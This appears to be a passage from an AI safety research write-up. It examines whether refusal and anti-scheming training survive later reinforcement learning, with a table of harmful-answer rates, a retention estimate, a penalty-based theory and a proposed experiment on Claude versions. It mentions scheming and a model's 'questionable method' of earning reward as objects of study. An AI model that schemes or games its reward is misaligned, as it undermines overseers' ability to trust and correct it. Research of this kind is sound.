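| 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 32 billion weights | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| 32 billion weights | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
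| 32 billion weights | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Harmful answers became slightly more common under reinforcement learning, and in the larger model the increase is too large to attribute to chance. It is still far smaller than the increase under supervised fine-tuning.

The same results give a rough retention ratio for the smaller model. Its pretrained version, which never had the instruction training, serves as the untreated copy. That version gave harmful answers 26.0 per cent of the time, and 28.6 per cent after similar reinforcement learning on mathematics. Instruction training therefore reduced harmful answers by 11.5 points before reinforcement learning and 11.8 points after it, so practically all of the effect lasted. Chance could shift the comparison by about 4 points in either direction, so the true ratio might be as low as two thirds. The two reinforcement learning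 runs also used slightly different methods.

This is the best evidence here that a behaviour can last with no further reward. The behaviour was refusal, which the model learned in its full instruction training rather than in a short alignment fine-tune, so this may be a favourable case. Khursheed and colleagues cite a more relevant 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the documents' effect on closely related questions also lasted through reinforcement learning that had no safety component.

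Cho and colleagues offer a theory of why reinforcement learning does so little damage. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible result for a given prompt is

new probability = old probability × e^(success rate / *β*) / total

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the model from the previous section that works honestly 30 per cent of the time, uses a questionable method 10 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. If both methods always succeed and *β* is 1, the new probabilities are 48, 16 and 36 per cent. The honest method is still exactly three times as likely as the questionable one. In Geodesic Research's version, which had no penalty, it pulled further ahead.

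The formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change for a harmful request that never comes up in training. But real models use the same weights for every prompt, which is the main reason to expect wash-out. Because the theory leaves this out, it cannot explain why there was so little wash-out.

A more plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works on answers the model has written itself, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers from elsewhere. In replay experiments, too, a model's own answers disturbed it less than other people's did. The penalty may also have helped, but it was weak in these runs (*β* was 0.0001 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger). The researchers also stopped the training early, and small losses could add up over the much longer reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

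Anthropic's four versions of Claude would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train each version in two equally long runs of reinforcement learning, one that rewards harmlessness and one that rewards only mathematics and code, after checking that bad conduct earns no extra reward on the mathematics and code tasks. The version without constitution documents would be the control in both runs. The gap between it and the other versions after the mathematics and code run would show how much of the documents' effect lasts without reward for harmlessness. Any larger gap after the harmlessness run would show how much the continued support adds.
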